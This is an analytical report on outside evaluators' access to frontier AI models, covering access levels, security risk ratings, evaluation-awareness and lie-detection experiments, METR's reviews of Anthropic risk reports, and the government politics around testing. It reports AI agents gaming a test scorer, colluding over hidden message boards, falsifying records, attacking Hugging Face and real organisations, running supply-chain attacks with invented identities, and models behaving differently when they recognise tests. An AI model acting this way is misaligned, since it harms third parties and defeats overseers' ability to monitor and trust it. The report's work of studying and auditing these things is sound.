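The AALs would discourage an auditor from presenting a three-week test as proof that a company is safe. But each level combines duration, technical access and knowledge of the company, which don't always occur together. An evaluator who had white-box access for two weeks and interviewed nobody would not fit any level. The support for the levels also comes mostly from other industries and from argument, since nobody has run AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits of the same company to see what AAL-1 misses. Stephen Casper helped write both January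 papers and the 2024 one, so three separate groups did not arrive at their shared preference for deeper access.

### The RUSI risk ratings

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a matrix by Hurel and colleagues that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm and that the harm would be much more difficult to cause without it. Some of the ratings follow.

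| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Getting past safeguards | Altering the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Medium | High | Not rated | Low |
| Read its internals | High | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Change its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See its training data | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues found that the ability to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, was the most dangerous kind of access overall. Querying the model and seeing the developer's test results were the least dangerous, but still carried some risk. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after a test make every kind of access riskier. The researchers therefore recommend ordinary security measures, such as logins that expire automatically, whatever access an evaluator has.

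The ratings come from three workshops, published research and consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples don't involve evaluators. In one, prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing trade secrets, and in another, a criminal used Claude to write ransomware. The LLaMA leak is more relevant, but Meta had let researchers download the weights, which remote access is meant to avoid. The matrix is more useful as a list of things to protect against than as evidence of how often outside testing causes harm.

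It is also hard to reconcile with Charnock and colleagues' view that AL2, which includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to create significant security risks. The risk depends largely on how the access is arranged. If an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's computers and the developer then deletes it, the public model stays the same. A malicious evaluator could still use the copy to plan a crime before it was deleted, so the developer would have to vet the evaluator's staff and monitor what they did.

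### Access for models that recognise tests

Evaluators' newest reason for wanting deeper access is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume such recognition affects every black-box test for dangers such as deception.

Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how OpenAI's o3 model behaved when its written reasoning did or did not mention being in a test. They edited the reasoning and counted how often the model acted covertly, for instance by withholding information. Removing its remarks about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another version of the experiment, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it can't edit a model's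 reasoning.

Anthropic used probes on the activations of Claude Mythos Preview to look for signs that the model was aware of being tested but had not written this down. It found such signs in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%. Another Anthropic study translated activations into sentences and found such signs 16% of the time. These percentages don't establish the true rate, but they make it hard to conclude that a model was unaware of a test just because its written reasoning didn't mention one.

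Apollo Research wants evaluators to have at least access to a model's raw written reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Where developers can already suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, it wants evaluators to be able to do so too. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by damping the related internal activity, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo Research also asks developers to give outsiders the same kinds of access as their own testers, unless the developers can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

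Apollo Research tests models for developers and would benefit from better access, but its request for equal access is reasonable. The developer has already built the tools, so sharing them should take less work than building new ones, and a developer that refused would have to justify it. But equal access would not help if the developer had never built the tool an evaluator needed.

### A hidden objective and unequal teams

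In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the value of access with an "auditing game". They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

The game worked like a proficiency test, because the organisers knew the right answer. The result supports the case for deeper access, at least when auditors don't know what they are looking for. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The teams may also have differed in skill or luck.

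### Fairness, manipulation and lies

Goyal and colleagues published a more systematic experiment in November 2026. They varied access to a model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power together. In each of three tasks, they trained a probe on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones. They did not use human auditors. Computing power meant the size of the probe, which ranged from about 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

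The fairness task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories, on artificial data. A classifier's fairness gap is the difference between its average prediction for one group and its average prediction for the other. The probe had to estimate this gap from between 4 and 100 queries.

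In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives an auditor's query but returns the model's response to a different one, chosen to reverse the answer while looking plausible. A lender might do this to hide that its model rejects certain applicants. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with about 1,500 small classifiers, and the probe had to decide whether each response was real.

The lie-detection task used four open language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, each with 24 to 72 billion weights, and conversations from a dataset called Liars' Bench. In the main test, the model received instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple factual statements. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

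Goyal and colleagues scored the last two tasks by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated response) than to a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Task and measure | More access | More queries or conversations | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03 | Reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
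| Manipulation (AUROC) | Raised it from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model, but not if the probe saw only the predictions | Rarely helped |
| Lies (AUROC) | One internal layer added 0.13 on average; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 with the most data |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap between groups depends only on the model's outputs. If each group has a 50% chance of a yes and the auditor sends half of n queries for each group, the simple estimate of the gap has a standard error of 1/√n. That error is 0.10 with 100 queries, and cutting it to 0.01 would take 10,000. Seeing inside the model does little to reduce that error.

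Control over how records are generated might reduce the number an auditor needs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) examines audits in which the developer does most of the computing and the auditor checks it. To verify a claimed statistic to within a margin g, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² fresh records from the population. If a program generates the records and the auditor can control its random choices, the number falls to the order of 1/g. For a margin of 1%, that is roughly 100 records instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. This is a mathematical result about certain kinds of audit, and an auditor of a real lender, for example, may have no such program.

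In the manipulation task, no amount of data helped a probe that saw only yes-or-no predictions, because the false answer was an ordinary one. The layer closest to the input helped because it still contained traces of the query the model had received. But 0.69 is a poor score for a detector, even as an average that includes probes with very little data. An auditor who could run the weights directly could simply repeat the query and compare the answers, though Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights.

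The lie detectors did much better. With one internal layer and 3,000 conversations, they reached an AUROC of 0.98. On average, access helped more than data, since 100 conversations with one internal layer (0.92) beat 3,000 without any (0.90). Full access raised the AUROC by 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone. Mistral was the only model for which more data could make up for missing layers.

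Even a score of 0.98 may not be good enough in practice. A detector with that score might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, it would raise about 75 false alarms for every lie it caught.

The probes also did badly on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing an answer, chose a wrong answer under pressure, or misdescribed themselves. The average AUROC with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For wrong answers under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and more access made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes overfit to one kind of lie. Some may have detected an instruction to deceive rather than the deception itself.

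### What the experiments mean for access rules

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers can sometimes trade access for data or computing, while Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. They can both be right, but about different tasks. A regulator that wants to know whether a hiring model favours men could ask for thousands of queries without seeing the company's secrets. But more queries would not have exposed the dishonest developer in the manipulation task. Requiring grey-box access for every audit would therefore provide more access than the hiring audit needs and possibly too little for the manipulation task.

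The lie-detection results suggest a compromise, because for three of the four models nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. A developer could share that layer's activations through a controlled interface without sharing the weights, which should satisfy some of the security concerns in the RUSI matrix. But Mistral's deeper layers were useful too, so a rule based on one model could fail for another, and the evaluator would need some way to request access to more layers.

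This somewhat weakens Apollo Research's argument. Deeper access allows evaluators to look inside a model for deception or awareness of being tested, but a probe that works on known examples may miss the kind that matters. This is less of a problem for the o3 experiment, which did not rely on a probe but changed the model's reasoning and measured what the model then did. Access that lets evaluators intervene may therefore be more useful for these questions than access that only lets them look, though it is also the most dangerous kind under RUSI's ratings.

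These simulations differ greatly from an audit of a leading model. The small classifiers took five numbers as input, and Goyal and colleagues could make as many classifiers as they needed. An auditor has one model, or a few versions of it, and no list of its real lies to train a probe on. The experiment was possible because researchers could see every layer of the open models, but the leading closed models are more capable and may hide things better. A better method might achieve more with the same access, so the scores are a minimum for what an auditor could do.

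The experiments also left out most of the work that takes up an evaluator's resources when it tests for dangerous abilities. A larger probe rarely helped to detect manipulation, but this has no bearing on whether an agent would succeed at a hacking task with ten times the compute. The simulations did not include reading internal documents or interviewing staff, which account for much of the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Goyal and colleagues also did not vary the length of the audit, though they list it among the things their method could measure. For now, the case for 20 business days instead of five rests mainly on evaluators' reports of work they had no time to do.

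## Outside reviews using confidential material, 2025 to 2026

Testing a model, even with full access to its internals, reveals little about the company that developed it. The developer knows how it trained the model, how well its monitoring works and how its staff use the model, but it publishes only part of this. In 2025 Anthropic began including such information in risk reports, which set out its arguments about how dangerous its models are. It let METR compare these arguments with non-public material.

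### The pilot review

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. This is the chance that a model acting against its developer's wishes would contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by planting flaws in safety research. The report described itself as practice for obligations Anthropic might take on later, and concluded that the risk was very low but not quite negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

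According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of the report on 20 August, along with the cuts it planned to make for the public version. The team also received a draft review by Anthropic's internal critics, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

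METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. For example, METR asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability, whether anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, and whether Anthropic knew anything else that its researchers would consider essential. An evaluator could hardly learn this by querying the model. The checklist also makes it harder for a developer to mislead an evaluator by staying silent, because the developer would have to give a false answer. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

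As a check, METR also got permission to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published the review, and that person's account broadly matched the company's. A single interview with a volunteer is a weak check, though the procedure could work well with more people.

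### An answer that changed

The checklist's most useful result was about the model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. But if a developer penalises a model during training for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, so innocent-looking reasoning becomes much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

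Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the risk report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic had tried to hide this. It looks like the kind of honest mistake that Brundage and colleagues expect when a company checks its own work.

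An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with the report. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. METR's main remaining disagreement was that it thought Opus 4 might be able to do simple kinds of misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing anything down. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

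METR relied on some information from Anthropic that it could not directly verify, including estimates of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute is a measure of computing power that accounts for better training methods, and it helps show whether a model is likely to be a big leap.

### Reviewing the redactions

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the company's cuts to the report. METR considered how much was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts reasonably balanced the company's interests with the public's, and whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report.

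METR found the cuts fairly small and justified. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed from one another. METR confirmed that the public version marked each cut where it occurred, so readers could be reasonably sure that nothing was missing elsewhere. Of the cut details, only the compute estimates and some of the differences between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 mattered to METR's assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had shared on these points.

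This is a reasonable compromise. Readers learn that the evidence exists, roughly what it concerns, and that METR found it consistent with the conclusion, but they can't check the evidence themselves.

Anthropic also reviewed METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement before publication and changed nothing. METR had an informal understanding that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to give Anthropic approval over METR's conclusions. But the two agreed on the main point, so this understanding was never seriously tested.

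### Later rounds

METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the following 13 months.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted draft, written answers, internal documents, one interview | Risk is low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Risk is very low but not negligible; several supporting claims are weak |
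| May 2026 | Automated research, February 2026 report | Additional non-public materials | Risk is very low, but the report does not show it |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August 2026 report | Anthropic's internal report only | Risk is probably low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August 2026 report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

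METR agreed with Anthropic's basic conclusion about catastrophic risk every time, but often for reasons not in Anthropic's report. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is a fair reason to worry less about Opus 4.6, but a reviewer judging a model before its release would not have such evidence.

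The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also thought AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it fully automated the work. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

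In both March and May, METR published a review of Anthropic's original report and another of a revised version, and recommended that readers use the first review. For the pilot, it had published only its review of the final draft and put the earlier count of issues in a footnote. Publishing both reviews is better for readers who want to know how careful the developer is without a reviewer's help. Readers who see only a corrected report and a mild review can't tell how many mistakes the reviewer had to catch.

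In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms that predated the standing agreements announced that September. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback.

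In their published review, Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the review to be published when it could have blocked it, but the public may never hear of critical reviews that a developer with a veto does block.

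Anthropic has also not firmly promised to continue these reviews. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 safety policy commits it only to work towards a practice of seeking public external review, and that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes.

### Most of the evidence redacted

METR had much better access for its two November publications. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), this access included test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR concluded from this material that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

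The terms were also clearer. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. This right was narrower than the veto Anthropic held over the October review.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe.

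McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up AI development, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, and a report warning about those risks should probably leave such details out.

But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about them. Having one trusted organisation read the evidence and report what it shows may be enough when the evidence is clear. But a second group of experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently, and no second group could examine this evidence. Readers also can't tell whether the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic influenced the interpretation.

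Still, the public learned more from the review than from Anthropic's own report about how much AI had accelerated the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

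### Keeping the developers' secrets

Developers are unlikely to share confidential material with an evaluator that might leak it. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on that model see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions without revealing anything. Even saying that METR does not have access to a particular model could help someone work out which models it can access.

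Under the same policy, when METR's staff comment on developers outside official publications, they must rely on public information and avoid sweeping judgements about a company. This restriction is probably necessary to keep developers' trust, but an employee who learns something alarming can make it public only through METR's official reports, which developers can redact.

According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information in either incident.

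### Four developers in one report

A review of one company's report can't show whether its problems are unusual. METR planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at several companies, examining each company as a whole instead of a single model, and then combine the assessments into a public report on the industry. Its first attempt, the *Frontier Risk Report*, was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

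METR examined the AI agents that these companies used internally, with particular attention to "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. Pre-release tests can miss these because a developer may use a model internally before releasing it. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust.

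A developer may find a joint report easier to accept than one about its own failings, since embarrassing evidence can appear as a problem for the whole industry. But a joint report covers only companies that agree to take part. It also becomes outdated quickly, and METR published this one on 19 May, two months after the assessment period ended.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave METR a chance to investigate a failure after it had happened. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were, by accident, impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

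OpenAI reached an agreement with METR on 29 July. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the findings and the terms.

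The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what was OpenAI using them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how badly the agents had damaged security, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also left out three questions that METR had earlier said such an inquiry should cover: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

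OpenAI also limited the period to 26 June through 13 July, but by its own account agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

### What the inquiry could and could not establish

Within these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it. Many agents realised that the attack was outside their task but helped anyway because they thought it would be useful to the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had successfully falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small test.

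The inquiry became more reliable as it went on. For the first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could easily have missed agents that used the message board for other things. The investigators raised the problem in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back. It eventually supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check for gaps, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

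This is good evidence that the two sets of records are consistent, but OpenAI supplied both. The investigators could ask for more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They saw no sign that OpenAI had withheld parts of the transcripts, and OpenAI attested that it had not.

The investigators also could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could read what the agents had done and could not rerun the situation with one detail changed, such as giving the agents only solvable tasks, to see whether they still attacked.

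Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had to give much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. These agents made mistakes and tended to take the attackers' point of view. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule it out. The broad findings are probably reliable because many records support them, but the accounts of individual agents' motives deserve more caution.

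OpenAI had agreed in advance that the report could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Readers would need that context to judge whether similar models might behave the same way. METR stated that the report noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

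The investigators also felt pressure from outside the contract. METR wrote in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their main claims. Evaluators rarely admit this so openly, and the admission supports Brundage and colleagues' suspicion that dependence on developers softens evaluators' reports.

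OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, says that work by METR and Redwood informed its analysis and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. METR had not seen the report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of METR's inquiry, so METR's involvement is not an endorsement of the report. Goyal and colleagues describe the METR inquiry as the only external investigation of the incident. The inquiry explains fairly well what the agents did, but the public still relies mainly on OpenAI's statements about whether the company could have prevented the attack and whether it has fixed the causes.

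OpenAI kept tighter control over a review of its internal monitoring that summer. METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA reported that they could not independently disclose the redactions.

### When the tests themselves cause harm

By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. Irregular, an outside security company, had built the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

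In the earliest case, from January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the computer it was supposed to attack. It tried to leave the task eight times but had no way to do so. It then found a machine belonging to a real organisation, mistook it for part of the exercise, and used a password it found there to gain administrator access. Anthropic's preliminary investigation found that the model considered in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party.

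Anthropic notified the organisation and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. This should be a useful check because the cause matters. Better test environments would solve much of the problem if the configuration mistake was mostly to blame, but if the models were too ready to ignore signs that their targets were real, they might do the same thing in ordinary use.

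Anthropic also temporarily stopped running many of its evaluations that give models internet access. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company strengthened its test environments and began monitoring web-search tests, which still need a connection, in real time. These precautions sensibly protect outsiders, but evaluators learn less in a sealed environment about what a model could do on the real internet, where an attacker would use it. An outside evaluator that wanted to run an internet-connected test on an unreleased model would also have to wait until the developer was satisfied that the test was safe.

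## Governments that control who may test, 2026

Until 2026, an outside evaluator that wanted to test an unreleased model mainly had to persuade the developer. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third. In September it reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI had the staff, the money and long-standing arrangements with both companies, but no right to access their models, and British ministers had to negotiate with the US government to protect its access.

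### AISI and CAISI compared

The British and American institutes do much the same job, and neither can demand access to a model or stop its release. The British institute is much bigger, even though Britain has no major AI developer of its own.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
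| Money | £66 million a year | About $15 million in 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's staff |
| Public reports on American models in 2026 | Several, with the models named | Reportedly told to pause its reports in June |

The figures for CAISI come from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress provided $10 million of CAISI's $15 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. No law sets out CAISI's duties, so an administration can easily rearrange them. Bills in Congress would put those duties into law.

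In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the Trump administration's hostility to Anthropic. A later director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*). The Commerce Department gave no public reason and temporarily put NIST's director in charge.

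Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in early May that CAISI had agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had updated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, though the agreements themselves may well have continued.

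AISI has closer ties to its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend their networks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's staff, who come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

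Transformer also points out that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers write those reports and CAISI may have reported problems that nobody wanted to publish. But it fits with the difference in money and staff between the two.

### The pause in CAISI's reports

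On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that its testing and research had continued as before.

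Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials at the end of June to let CAISI resume publishing where possible. In his letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that public findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He accepted that some of the work belongs with the National Security Agency (NSA), which has far more experience with cyberattacks.

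Some secrecy may be justified, but an evaluator can usually publish a score without revealing the method of attack, as AISI does. A complete halt also withholds results that wouldn't help attackers, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests.

CAISI published again on 23 July, releasing *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) jointly with AISI. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, so the institutes could test it without permission. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser.

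| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (also Chinese) | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not interfere, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The assessment gives individual scores for the two Chinese models but only an average for the American ones, which the institutes did not name, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In 2024 the same two institutes had published Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores by name. The 2026 assessment shows that American models are better at hacking, but not which one is best or how much they differ from one another.

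AISI continued to name American models when it published alone. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other programs rely on. The model did this in 29.2% of AISI's simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). It invented identities to get its code accepted, though no real systems were involved. AISI published this four days after news broke that the White House wanted to restrict AISI's access to OpenAI's models, so it evidently did not withhold findings to win favour.

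### Early access for the US government

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency have to develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and decide how capable a model must be to fall under the framework. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

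Outsiders can't check whether a classified test measures the right thing, and a developer may not know in advance whether the rules will cover its model.

The phrase "other trusted partners" also matters to foreign evaluators. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, a developer that follows the framework would show its model to the US government before showing it to AISI.

On 12 June, before any such framework existed, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It did so through export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. A member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality in that time.

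The government worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness was narrow at most. The models returned on 1 July, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to coverage linked from ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

CAISI, the government's own specialist evaluator, had the access and expertise that outside evaluators ask for, though its findings appear to have made little difference to this decision. It seems to have tested one of the models days before the withdrawal, and officials briefed Fall on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

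Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that OpenAI agreed, and cited a source who said both sides considered the model about as capable as Mythos.

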